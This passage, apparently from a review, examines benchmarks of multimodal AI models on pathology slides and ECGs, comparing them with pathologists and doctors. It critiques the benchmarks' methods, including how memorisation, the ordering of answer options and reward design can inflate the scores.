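The pathologist then chooses fields, the small areas visible at one time under the microscope, and examines them at high power to assess the size and internal texture of the nuclei and look for dividing cells. Neither view is enough alone, so pathologists switch between low and high power until the findings are consistent. For example, a bland-looking gland is reassuring only if the low-power view shows no invasion.

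The pathologist next considers look-alikes. A cellular fibroadenoma, which is benign, also mixes ducts with connective tissue but has a sharp border. Invasive lobular carcinoma grows as small cells in single file. If H&E is not enough to tell them apart, the pathologist orders other stains or genetic tests. Zhang and colleagues expected H&E alone to establish the exact diagnosis in 194 of their 436 teaching cases and to suggest it in another 221. The other 21 needed further tests. Finally, the pathologist grades the tumour, in this case as benign, borderline or malignant, and writes the report.

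A multiple-choice question about one region image removes much of this work.

| Step | What remains for the model |
|---|---|
| Scan the slide at low power | Nothing |
| Choose fields to magnify | Nothing |
| Judge the architecture | Whatever fits inside the region |
| Judge the nuclei | The whole step, if the magnification is high enough |
| Order further stains | Nothing |
| Exclude look-alikes | Comparing the listed options, without having to think of them |
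| Grade the lesion | The whole step, but only if the question asks for a grade |
| Write the report | Nothing |

### Recognition and diagnosis on single images

*DrVD-Bench*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), groups questions by stage of diagnosis. The basic questions ask what kind of image it is or, for a slide, which stain or magnification it shows. The later ones ask about the organ or tissue, the lesion and the diagnosis. The researchers tested 19 models, none newer than April 2025, on tissue images, X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound. The scores below combine all five kinds of image, so they only partly reflect performance on pathology.

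| Model | Basic information | Organ or tissue | Lesion | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 65% | 52% | 54% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86% | 66% | 41% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 57% | 50% | 54% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B, a medical model | 85% | 58% | 54% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 54% | 56% | 52% |

Scores dropped steeply after the basic level, but 12 of the 19 models did better on diagnosis questions than on lesion questions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can reach a diagnosis without identifying the evidence for it. That may be true, but this comparison supports it only weakly, because each image came with only one question and the lesion questions may have been harder.

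A second part of the benchmark contained questions about the organ, the lesion and the diagnosis for the same 487 images, 87 of them from pathology. The order reversed in this part, where all five models with published results scored lower on diagnosis questions than on lesion questions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48% on diagnosis and 51% on the lesion, while GPT-4o scored 40% and 45%.

Working in steps did not help these models. Gemini scored 48% on diagnosis when each question was asked separately. Its score fell to 35% when its earlier answers stayed in the conversation, probably because early mistakes led to later ones, and rose to 55% when it was given all the questions at once. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, at 40%, 40% and 41%.

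*Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology* (Lu, Cheng and Gopalan, 2026) separates recognising an image from reasoning from it more cleanly. The study used 208 questions from first- and second-year medical school examinations at an Australian university, 99 of them on histology (tissue under the microscope). The researchers removed the patient histories, so the models had little except the image to go on. Each model answered every question three times in separate conversations and received credit only if all three answers were right.

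In this November 2025 test, ChatGPT-5.1 scored 75.5% overall, Gemini 2.5 59.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.8% and Grok 4 34.6%. On the 99 histology questions, ChatGPT gave 12 more correct answers than Gemini, 35 more than Claude and 39 more than Grok.

Of the 208 questions, 101 only required the model to recognise a structure or feature. The other 107 also required it to interpret what it recognised, for instance to reach a diagnosis. The last column below divides the second score by the first.

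| Model | Recognition only | Recognition and reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 68.2% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 65.3% | 54.2% | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.5% | 35.5% | 0.73 |
| Grok 4 | 39.6% | 29.9% | 0.76 |

Lu and colleagues stress that every model did worse when it had to reason, but a model that fails to recognise the tissue will usually fail the reasoning question too. If recognition was equally hard in both groups of questions, dividing a model's accuracy on the reasoning questions by its accuracy on the recognition questions estimates how often it reasoned correctly once it had recognised the image. By this estimate, Grok failed at recognition 60% of the time and at reasoning in about a quarter of the remaining cases. For ChatGPT, the two steps reduced accuracy by about the same amount. These estimates are rough because the two groups used different questions,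 and they cover radiology and surgical anatomy as well as histology.

Answer options helped here as well. ChatGPT scored 84.9% on questions with options and 67.8% on those without. The university wrote the questions for its students, but the study reports no student scores, so it does not show how the models compare with students.

### Tissue images reduced to their nuclei

In a breast cancer experiment, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, asked six models to classify tissue as benign or malignant. They used 58 H&E images, 26 malignant and 32 benign, each with a matching black-and-white mask that marks where some of the nuclei lie and leaves out everything else. In March 2026, each model classified every case five times from the image, five times from the mask and five times from both, which produced 5,220 answers.

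| Input | Mean accuracy | Mean stated confidence (0–100) | Cases with conflicting answers over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 69.4% | 79.8 | 40.5% |
| Mask | 49.6% | 67.6 | 76.4% |
| Both | 68.0% | 79.5 | 53.7% |

With the mask, the models scored below the 55.2% that calling every case benign would have scored. Adding the mask to the image did not help on average either, and ChatGPT 5.3 gave 31 fewer correct answers out of 290 with both than with the image alone.

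The averages combine very different results from individual models. When given the image, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3%, ChatGPT 5.3 83.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 67.6%. Grok 4.2 almost always answered "malignant", which gave it perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also detected every cancer but correctly classified only 34.4% of the benign cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 detected just 26.9% of the cancers.

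Gemini's score is suspiciously high, given that the best specialised classifiers on this dataset reach about 97% and the images have been public since 2008. Güler and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains it, because the file names of both the images and the masks include the diagnosis, yet Gemini scored only 50.3% on the masks. But Gemini could have memorised which images were malignant without memorising the same for the masks, so its chance-level score on the masks does not rule out memorisation.

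Güler and colleagues infer that the models depend on surface features such as texture and fail to use spatial structure. The mask is a poor test of this because it omits the glands and connective tissue, which carry most of the architecture, and marks only some of the nuclei. Pathologists seldom see such images, and none took the test. They, or a classifier trained on the masks, might also have scored near 50%, which would mean the masks lacked the information needed to answer the question. Replacing the image with a mask also removes colour, texture and tissue structure together, so the drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to texture.

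The test with both inputs is more informative because the models still had the full image. If the mask contained nothing useful, a model that read images well would ignore it and score the same as before. Gemini changed only two of its 290 answers. The mask interfered with ChatGPT's answers, and more of its errors than before were probably false alarms about nuclei, as was the case across the six models combined.

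The confidence scores are the most useful result for a clinic. With the mask, confidence fell by 12 points, but accuracy fell by 20. The models were on average 5.6 points more confident when right than when wrong with the image, but 0.8 points less confident when right with the mask. A doctor could therefore not have used the stated confidence to identify wrong answers given with the mask.

### Diagnosing a case from several fields

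CaseScope comes closer to a pathologist's work because it shows the model several fields from one lesion, ordered from low to high power. For the 436 teaching cases, four pathologists independently photographed fields from each slide and then agreed on the most representative ones. A second set has 800 cases from published atlases. The model usually also gets the specimen site, such as "breast". It must first name the diagnosis without options and then, in a separate question, choose it from ten options that include any classic look-alikes.

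Zhang and colleagues tested 28 open models and four proprietary ones. They also gave 120 of the teaching cases to eight human readers, two at each level of training. Each human score below is the average of two readers' scores.

| Reader or model | Choosing from ten options | Naming the exact diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Second-year residents | 68.8% | 52.5% |
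| Third-year residents | 77.9% | 65.0% |
| Attending (fully trained) pathologists | 86.3% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, proprietary | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, proprietary | 75.8% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna, proprietary | 62.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, proprietary | 61.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, open | 53.3% | 27.5% |
| Patho-R1-7B, open, made for pathology | 37.5% | 36.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 performed like a third-year resident on both tasks, a strong result for a general model. GPT-5.6-sol nearly matched it when given options but fell to the level of a first-year resident without them. Pathologists don't work from a list of ten candidates, so the right-hand column better reflects practical skill. The software that graded the models' free-text answers was somewhat stricter than a pathologist, so those scores may be a little low.

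The readers answered each multiple-choice question once, while the models answered it ten times with the options in a different order each time. On all 436 teaching cases, the best single-pass score was 78.3%, but no model was right in all ten orders on more than 61.7% of the cases. The best open model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 50.6% on a single pass to 17.9% across all ten orders. Almost two thirds of its correct single-pass answers were therefore on cases that it got wrong in at least one other order. Reformatting tables exposes the same weakness, although the evidence in this task is far harder to read. Nobody has measured how often pathologists would change their answers if the options were reordered.

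#### Which errors are most common

The models' wrong answers tend to be look-alikes of the correct diagnosis. In cases where the options included a classic look-alike, 26.6% of the open models' wrong answers were look-alikes, compared with the 14.7% expected if errors were spread evenly. For the proprietary models, the figure was 33–45%. A stronger model's mistakes are therefore closer to those a trainee might make, and also harder to spot.

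Calling a cancer harmless is the more dangerous error. When the models sorted cases into non-neoplastic, benign, borderline and malignant, Claude Haiku 5.5 called 10.3% of malignant or in situ cases (cancers that have not yet invaded) benign or non-neoplastic. The rate was 11.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 19.4% for GPT-5.6-sol and 33.6% for GPT-5.6-luna. All four rates were higher on the atlas cases, ranging from 21.6% to 46.4%. Qwen2-VL-7B missed only 3.3%, but this does not show that it diagnoses well, because it also labelled 89.9% of the benign and non-neoplastic cases malignant or borderline.

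The models differed more on grading. On a test of only 44 cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded 79.5% correctly under every ordering of the answer options, while no open model exceeded 36.4%.

#### Do the models see the findings?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models recognised the features behind a diagnosis by asking them to judge statements as true or false. For the phyllodes tumour, one true statement describes leaf-like folds and an infiltrative border, and one false statement describes the sharp border of a fibroadenoma. The open models had a median score of 62.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the images raised their scores by a median of only 3.4 points. The proprietary models scored 83–93%.

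Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 83.0% of the statements correctly without any images and 93.2% with them, so those high scores may overstate how well models perceive the images. Even without images, a model may notice which two of the four statements fit together, because the false ones describe other diseases. With the images, it may also recognise the disease as a whole and then deduce the expected features. Asking models to point to each feature on the slide would be a stricter test. For the atlas cases, the researchers did ask which field showed a described finding. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 61.5% of these questions correctly in every order of the options, whereas always naming the same image would have scored 31.5%.

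Another test withheld either the low-power views or the specimen site. When the open models saw only the highest-power field, their scores on the ten-option question changed by between −7.1 and +2.1 points. Removing the specimen site lowered the scores of 25 of the 28 models, by up to 9.4 points. Removing this one word often lowered scores more than removing all the low-power views. On atlas cases with at least three fields, the two mattered about equally. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test on the proprietary models, so it is unknown whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 combines the views as a pathologist does.

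#### What the reference diagnosis is worth

Even the attending pathologists disagreed with the official answer on about one case in seven. Some of their differing answers were surely mistakes, but others may reflect real disagreement, since the official answer is the diagnosis under which the teaching pathologists had filed the case. A language model flagged 64 of the 436 cases as doubtful, and a pathologist re-examined them. The other 372 kept their original diagnosis without a second opinion. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a perfect reader would score about 95%, and a model that had learned the labellers' habits could score higher.

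The two attendings scored 84.2% and 88.3%, but similar totals do not mean they agreed on individual cases. The benchmark also leaves out some of the distinctions on which pathologists are most likely to disagree. For example, it never includes both atypical ductal hyperplasia and low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, two breast conditions that H&E cannot reliably separate, as options in the same question. This is fair to the models, but pathologists still see such cases in practice.

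Because experts chose the fields, Zhang and colleagues describe their benchmark as a test of textbook-level reasoning, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for use in diagnosis. Scores also depended on which textbook the cases came from. On the 347 diseases in both sets, the proprietary models scored 13 points lower on the atlas cases than on the teaching cases. The atlas cases had fewer fields, but that explains only part of the difference.

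### The same diagnosis in different words

Pathologists may write "invasive ductal carcinoma" or "infiltrating ductal carcinoma" for the same disease. Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PathLang*, measured how much such choices affect nine models that match images with text. These models do not write answers. They turn an image into a vector *v* and a description into a vector *t*, then measure the angle between them:

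similarity = *v* · *t* / (‖*v*‖ ‖*t*‖)

The diagnosis with the highest similarity is the prediction. Because the models accept only small tiles, the researchers cut each slide into *N* tiles and averaged the vectors of the *K* tiles most similar to the description, where *K* is a fixed share of *N* but at least 10. They tried several shares and reported the best one for each model, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

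With one standard description per diagnosis, no model did well across the five slide collections. The best accuracy was 63.9% for deciding whether a lymph node contained cancer and 34.4% for assigning one of six prostate grades. Cheng and colleagues then used nine other descriptions of each diagnosis, all approved by pathologists. Some used different terms, and others varied in style from a keyword to a clinical report. The table shows accuracy on 499 lymph node slides with four possible classes. The accuracies in the last column use the average of all nine text vectors and are calculated from the published percentage changes.

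| Model | Standard description | One of the nine, chosen at random | All nine averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 62.9% | 32.3% | 12.8% |
| KEEP | 60.5% | 41.7% | 50.2% |
| MUSK | 29.3% | 27.2% | 59.9% |
| PathGen-CLIP | 8.6% | 29.8% | 8.4% |

The slides and the correct answers were the same throughout, but CONCH outperformed MUSK by a wide margin with the standard description, while MUSK did better on average across the nine others.

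However, CONCH's 62.9% accuracy came with a class-averaged F1 score of only 0.199. A model that gave every slide the same label, and was right 62.9% of the time, would have an F1 of 2 × 0.629 / 1.629 = 0.772 for that class and zero for the other three, an average of 0.193. CONCH was therefore doing little more than repeating the most common answer. For such a model, new wording may only change which answer it repeats, so that accuracy rises or falls sharply with the size of that class. These swings are therefore not good evidence that a model has gained or lost understanding.

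KEEP was steadier. When it only had to detect cancer in a lymph node, it scored 63.3% with the standard description and 61.7% with a random one. Cheng and colleagues did not test models such as Claude or GPT-5.6, which can draw on far more text to recognise synonyms, so the results do not carry over directly to them. No pathologists took the test either. Still, the results show that a hospital should try its own vocabulary on an image-matching model before trusting a published score.

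### Reading a whole slide

*A Versatile Pathology Co-pilot via Reasoning Enhanced Multimodal Large Language Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SmartPath-R1, a VLM that accepts both whole slides and region images. Its results are some of the best evidence that training can improve slide reading. On questions about whole slides, it averaged 69.5%, compared with 50.5% for Patho-R1, the next best model, and 36.0% for Qwen2.5-VL, the general model whose design it builds on. It also led the second-best model by 15.5 points in classifying whole slides. Across 72 tasks, including finding and outlining cells, it ranked first in 68.

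The training had two stages. First, the model learned to reproduce correct answers from about 2.1 million examples, some 180,000 of them whole slides. In the second stage, it wrote a group of answers to each question, and software gave each one a reward *r* for being correct and for following the required format. The training then favoured answers that did better than the rest of their group, as measured by:

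*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The method needs no examples of a pathologist's reasoning, which are expensive to collect. However, for questions with a fixed answer, the reward depends on the final choice and the format of the response, so a correct diagnosis can receive the full reward even if the findings in the explanation are false.

In one published example, SmartPath-R1 correctly identified a brain tumour as an anaplastic astrocytoma and gave the absence of dividing cells as one reason for ruling out glioblastoma, a more aggressive tumour. Yet the system shrinks every whole slide to at most 1,024 visual tokens. If each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, as the design suggests, a slide 20 mm wide becomes an image about 1,000 pixels wide, which is too coarse to show individual nuclei. On a slide of that size, the model could not have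 seen whether any cells were dividing, so that reason could not have come from the image.

The correct answer may still have come from the slide, since larger features such as dead tissue and dense areas of tumour remain visible when the image is shrunk. It may also have come from the question or from knowing which tumours are common. Repeating the whole-slide questions without the images would help to separate these explanations.

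The comparison with other models is also uneven, because SmartPath-R1 had trained on other slides from several of the test collections, while the competing models had mostly learned from single region images. SmartPath-R1 also led on slide collections that Xu and colleagues kept out of training, including one of lung cancer and one of lymph nodes, which is better evidence that it learned something general about tissue. To find something as small as a dividing cell, a system would have to return to the full-resolution slide and zoom in, as a pathologist does.

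## Electrocardiograms and other physiological signals

An ECG fits on one page, so a model does not have to search for the relevant area as it would on a tissue slide. The hard part is measuring accurately, since many findings depend on distances of a few millimetres. Software can make the same measurements from the recorded signal, so researchers can check each step of a model's reading as well as its diagnosis.

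### Reading an ECG in order

Doctors learn to read an ECG in a fixed order so that one striking abnormality does not distract them from the rest. They start with the heart rate in beats per minute, which is 60 divided by the number of seconds between beats. Then they judge the rhythm by checking whether the beats are evenly spaced and whether a P wave precedes each QRS complex. In atrial fibrillation, the spacing is irregular and there are no organised P waves.

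Next, the reader measures the intervals. A PR interval above 200 ms is prolonged, as is a QRS complex wider than 120 ms. The QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, shortens as the heart speeds up, so it needs a correction for heart rate. With RR as the time between beats in seconds, Bazett's formula is:

QTc = QT / √RR

When corrected for heart rate, a QT interval of 380 ms remains 380 ms at 60 beats per minute but becomes 491 ms at 100. The second value is well above the 450 ms limit that *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh, 2026) used for all patients.

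The reader then compares wave shapes across leads. Leads II, III and aVF, for example, face the heart's lower wall, and V1 to V4 face the front. If the ST segment, which lies between the QRS complex and the T wave, is raised in neighbouring leads, the patient may be having a heart attack in the wall those leads face.

A diagnosis usually depends on a combination of findings. In left bundle branch block, a conduction fault on the left side of the heart, the QRS complex is wide, V1 and V2 have deep S waves, and the leads facing the left side show upright complexes with notched R waves. A wide QRS complex alone could also indicate a block on the right. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took a similar reading order from a textbook and trained a model to follow it.

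### A test of every step

Oh and colleagues built ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark from two public collections, PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG. To compute the correct answers, their software marks the waves with a neural network. It then applies rules to search again for missed P waves, allow only one T wave per beat, and accept a wave only if it appears at the same time in at least four of the twelve leads. Next, it measures the waves and reports a PR interval as prolonged if it exceeds 200 ms in most beats. Finally, it follows logic diagrams checked by three internal medicine specialists and covering 17 diagnoses, including heart blocks, thickened heart muscle, extra beats and heart attacks.

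The published accuracy of the wave detection is weak evidence that these measurements are right, because it counts a boundary as correct if it lies within 150 ms of an expert's mark. An error of that size could turn a PR interval of 160 ms into one of 310 ms. The human checks are more reassuring. Specialists reviewed 147 ECGs, one for each route to a diagnosis in each collection, and the researchers reviewed the rest and replaced any that failed. They kept only ECGs on which the software agreed with the collection's own label, and left out borderline cases such as a PR interval of 205 ms. That left 6,443 textbook-like cases, slightly more than half of them without the diagnosis in question.

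The model first answers a yes-or-no question about whether the ECG suggests a particular diagnosis. It then goes through four steps for each finding that the diagnosis requires. In total, it answers about 11 questions per case.

| Step | Example for left bundle branch block | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Select a criterion | Which criterion should the reader check? | A list of criteria |
| Identify the finding | Is the QRS duration prolonged? | Yes or no |
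| Ground the finding | Which leads or time segment show it, and in which range does the value fall? | Five leads, several segments, five ranges |
| Decide | Do the findings so far suggest left bundle branch block? | Yes, no, or further findings required |

A chain counts as complete only if every answer is right. A separate score, which Oh and colleagues call ground-truth reasoning-based diagnosis accuracy (GT-RDA), measures how often the model makes the right final decision when given the entire correct chain up to that point.

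Four of the models specialise in ECGs. PULSE reads images, GEM and ECG-R1 can take both images and signals, and OpenTSLM takes only signals. In this test, every model except OpenTSLM received images. The table shows results for PTB-XL, and scores on MIMIC-IV-ECG follow the same pattern. Two doctors also took the test on 73 of the PTB-XL cases.

| Reader | First guess | Completed chains | Diagnosis with correct findings supplied | Depth (0–4) |
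|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7% | 6.3% | 85.7% | 1.99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7% | 6.8% | 92.0% | 2.08 |
| Hulu-Med 32B, medical | 57.1% | 2.9% | 99.3% | 1.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, general | 53.7% | 5.8% | 87.5% | 1.52 |
| ECG-R1-RL, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.9% | 6.4% | 22.6% | 1.79 |
| GEM | 84.4% | 4.4% | 67.3% | 1.34 |
| PULSE | 81.4% | 3.9% | 34.5% | 1.24 |
| OpenTSLM | 54.2% | 0.7% | 37.1% | 0.18 |
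| Random answers | 49.7% | 0.2% | 33.7% | 0.32 |
| General practitioner | 86.3% | 56.2% | 72.6% | 3.47 |
| Internal medicine specialist | 86.3% | 71.2% | 89.0% | 3.73 |

GPT-5.2's scores suggest a failure of perception. It usually reaches the right diagnosis when given the correct findings, but it can seldom extract them from the trace. Once a model has the findings, it doesn't need the ECG. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.3% with the supplied findings even when the researchers withheld the image. The GT-RDA column therefore mostly measures inference from text. This inference is fairly easy because the chain already includes whether each finding is present, so the model only has to apply a textbook rule.

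ECG-R1-RL shows almost the opposite pattern. Its first guess is about as accurate as the doctors', but with all the findings supplied it scores 23%, worse than random answers. Most of this drop seems to come from the answer format, because the model often chose "further findings required" when nothing was missing. When the researchers removed that option, its accuracy with all or nearly all of the findings was about 90%. The 23% score is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot infer. But its first guess was already right 86% of the time without any help, so the 90% is not strong evidence of inference either.

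ECG-R1's first guesses depend on the ECG rather than on clues in the question. Their accuracy fell to 50.1% when the researchers withheld the image and to 54.2% when they substituted another patient's. The model seems to have learned the overall appearance of an ECG with a given diagnosis, but not how to locate and measure the waves that justify the diagnosis. Its first guesses were 32 points more accurate than those of Qwen3-VL-8B, the general model it came from, but the share of chains it completed was less than one percentage point higher. Some of the 32 points may reflect familiarity, since ECG-R1 was trained on ECGs from the same two collections.

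Experienced doctors also recognise many diagnoses at a glance, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their test penalises this. But unlike the models, both doctors could then point to the evidence for their diagnoses.

### Where the chains break

A completion rate of 6% may exaggerate how badly a model reads. A reader who answered each of twelve questions correctly 80% of the time would complete only 0.8¹² ≈ 7% of chains. Even the doctors, who got at least 87% of every type of question right on these cases, failed to complete 29% and 44% of their chains.

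The depth score helps to separate errors that accumulate from errors that occur early. It counts how many of the four steps a model passes within one finding before its first mistake. The researchers then supply the correct answers before the next finding, so mistakes do not carry over. The imaginary 80% reader would have a depth of 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 2.36. A reader who was right about 74% of the time at every step would match GPT-5.2's depth of 1.99, so the average alone does not show where models fail. Accuracy by question type, which Oh and colleagues report for three models on the doctors' cases, is more informative.

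| Question | GEM | ECG-R1-RL | Gemini 3 Flash | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion? | 60.4% | 85.2% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Is the finding present? | 63.7% | 73.1% | 61.0% | 93.4% |
| Which leads? | 48.8% | 53.7% | 68.3% | 100% |
| Which time segment? | 27.5% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| Which range of values? | 26.2% | 29.9% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Is the diagnosis established? | 33.0% | 35.7% | 67.0% | 92.3% |

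Gemini 3 Flash nearly always identifies what to look for, but it is only somewhat better than chance at deciding whether the finding is present, and it picks the right range out of five 36% of the time. If errors are independent, its chance of passing every step for a finding that needs both a time segment and a measurement is 0.962 × 0.610 × 0.533 × 0.364 × 0.670 = 0.076. About 8% of chains would therefore be correct through the first such finding, compared with 86% for the specialist. The models' errors occur early enough that a short chain can expose them.

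Two changes to the rules made little difference. Ignoring wrong answers to the intermediate decisions raised GPT-5.2's completion rate only to 8.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's to 11.3%. When models had to state locations and values freely instead of choosing from a list, Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell slightly, to 6.3%.

They also measured depth without the ECG, and it fell from 2.08 to 1.88 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.79 to 1.51 for ECG-R1-RL. A model can earn much of its depth score without the ECG, because choosing a criterion doesn't require one and half of all yes-or-no guesses are right. Even so, the ECG added only 0.2 steps per finding for Gemini 3 Flash.

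Xu and colleagues, whose ECG study separates perception from deduction, agree that leading general models have learned the rules but report features that are not in the signal. They reach a different conclusion about models trained on signals, such as OpenTSLM, which perceived well in their tests but lacked the knowledge for deduction. They had an AI agent write code to test perception by checking each stated finding against the signal. The code confirmed 83% of the findings in cardiologists' notes. When they reversed the findings, for example from ST elevation to ST depression, only 12.4% of the notes passed every check.

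The two studies probably reach different conclusions about OpenTSLM because they tested it differently. Xu and colleagues checked whichever findings the model mentioned. Oh and colleagues had it answer a series of unfamiliar questions, and the smallest models often gave irrelevant or repetitive responses. OpenTSLM's depth of 0.18, which is below the score for random answers, therefore reflects a failure to follow the format more than a failure to perceive.

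### How ECG-R1 learned to explain itself

The training of ECG-R1 suggests why it might diagnose well without being able to locate the evidence. Jin and colleagues used software to measure the waves in real recordings, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, turned the measurements into 30,000 written explanations in the textbook's order. After learning to imitate these, ECG-R1 wrote its own explanations and received a reward for each:

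*R* = *R*(format) + *R*(diagnosis) + λ*R*(evidence)

The evidence reward, weighted by λ, is the share of key phrases from the reference explanation that appear at the matching step of the model's text, averaged over six steps. A phrase such as "wide QRS" earns the same reward whether the model measured the QRS complex or first recognised the disease and then added the words that usually go with it.

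On 2,381 test ECGs, ECG-R1 scored 80.3 out of 100 for diagnosis, ahead of GEM (74.7), PULSE (66.1), GPT-5.1 Instant (31.5) and Gemini 3 Pro (13.4). DeepSeek-V3.1 graded the answers and may have favoured ECG-R1's style, because it had also written that model's training explanations. However, four cardiologists who rated explanations for 100 of the cases also preferred ECG-R1. They gave it 4.38 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, compared with 3.90 for PULSE, 3.84 for GEM and 2.66 for GPT-5.1 Instant.

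Jin and colleagues also tested the models on the same ECG supplied as an image or as a signal, which is similar to rewriting a table in another format. GEM's diagnosis score fell by up to 28% when it received only the signal. ECG-R1's score fell less, and with either input alone it was still higher than GEM's with both. ECG-R1's explanations from the image and from the signal also overlapped more in wording, at 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for GEM. But this overlap is partly due to ECG-R1's fixed template, and it does not measure how often the diagnosis changed.

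Comparisons between ECG models and general ones also become outdated quickly. *LEAP-LLM*, an ECG model from November 2026, still uses GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its proprietary baselines.

### ECGs from hospital patients

Soubh used 70 less tidy ECGs, taken from consecutive patients on a heart rhythm ward in Göttingen, Germany. In July and August 2025, the study tested six general models with nine questions about each ECG, after removing the machine's printed measurements. Two doctors set the correct answers, agreeing on 97.3% of them before discussing the rest.

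ChatGPT-5 did best, with a plain accuracy of 78.3%, but always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 79%. The general models' balanced accuracy ranged from 50.1% to 61.8%, and their agreement with the doctors did not exceed a kappa of 0.39 on any question.

| Finding | ECGs with the finding | Detected by ChatGPT-5 | Most detected by any general model |
|---|---|---|---|
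| Atrial fibrillation | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| First-degree heart block | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Conduction block with wide QRS | 25 | 15 | 21 |
| Prolonged QTc | 22 | 5 | 10 |
| ST changes suggesting poor blood supply | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Abnormal electrical axis | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Premature ventricular beats | 10 | 1 | 1 |

ChatGPT-4 detected the 21 conduction blocks, but it also reported a block in 41 of the 45 patients without one. A consistent mistake about paper speed cannot explain its answers. The ECGs used 50 mm per second, and a model that assumed the more common 25 would double every interval. It would then find wide QRS complexes in almost everyone, but it would find prolonged PR intervals in almost everyone too, and ChatGPT-4 reported first-degree block in only six patients. Either it did not measure the intervals, or its measurements were very unreliable.

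In January 2026, Soubh gave the same ECGs to PULSE-7B. Its balanced accuracy was 64.4% with detailed questions and 69.2% with a short request for a cardiologist's impression. On rhythm it reached up to 86.3%, while no general model exceeded 55.8%. But with the detailed questions, the best general model scored higher than PULSE on heart block, conduction block, QTc, ST changes and electrical axis. Soubh suggests that PULSE learned visual patterns, such as irregular spacing and odd-looking beats, better than it learned to measure intervals. This fits the high first-guess scores and poor grounding in ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark, but 70 ECGs are too few to confirm it. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 22 points in overall accuracy. It did not compare the language models with a conventional neural network, but *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image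 Classification* (2026) made that comparison for ECG images.

Newer models did no better on *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a set of 13 cardiology tasks based on records from a Shanghai hospital. The seven models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and the latest of the seven dated from May 2026. When they had to describe and diagnose an ECG in their own words, they averaged 17.25 out of 100, and the best scored 20.15. But they averaged 86.38, with every model above 84, at combining test reports that were already written into a summary.

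The score combines the share of required points that an answer contains with a judgement of its overall quality. On emergency treatment, the quality score was 52 points higher than the share of required points, because answers sounded sensible but were incomplete. On ECGs, the two measures differed by less than 2 points, so answers were poor by both, and a strict checklist cannot be the main reason for the low scores.

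CardioBench also has weaknesses. Li and colleagues report no score for doctors on the same ECGs, and they did not repeat the task without images. On the five-option ethics questions, the models averaged 17.34%, below the 20% expected from guessing, and the researchers recommend checking the answer key for those questions. Undetected errors in the answer key could also have lowered the ECG scores, though the other hospital ECG results make very low scores believable.

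### Does the patient's own ECG change the answer?

In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested whether models benefit from an ECG when they also have the patient's records. The models had to predict admission to intensive care or one of six kinds of deterioration, such as cardiac arrest, ninety minutes after a patient arrived in an emergency department. They received the same text about each patient with either the patient's own ECG, an ECG from someone with a different outcome, or no ECG.

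A model benefits from the right ECG only if it does better with the patient's own ECG than with either no ECG or another person's. Liang and colleagues use "ECG neglect" for cases where the patient's own ECG gives no advantage over either alternative, and "ECG confusion" for cases where it beats no ECG but not another person's. With ECG confusion, a test that only removes the image would show a gain from the ECG and wrongly suggest that the model had used information about this patient.

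None of the four open models tested, which included Qwen3.8-27B and MedGemma 1.5, benefited consistently from the patient's own ECG. For intensive care, all four did slightly worse with the patient's own ECG than with another person's. For deterioration, only the two Qwen models did better with the patient's own ECG than under both other conditions.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B with several methods. One was LoRA, a common and inexpensive form of fine-tuning that adjusts the model with a small number of added weights. Their own method leaves the model unchanged and adds four trained vectors in front of the image. The text cannot draw on these vectors directly, so they can affect the answer only through the image. Part of the training increases the margin

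*m* = ln *p*(correct answer | own ECG) − ln *p*(correct answer | other ECG).

The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Task and training | Own ECG | Another patient's ECG | No ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, untrained | 52.3% | 52.5% | 53.4% |
| Intensive care, LoRA | 74.7% | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Intensive care, image vectors | 70.6% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Deterioration, LoRA | 69.2% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
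| Deterioration, image vectors | 67.5% | 62.1% | 55.6% |

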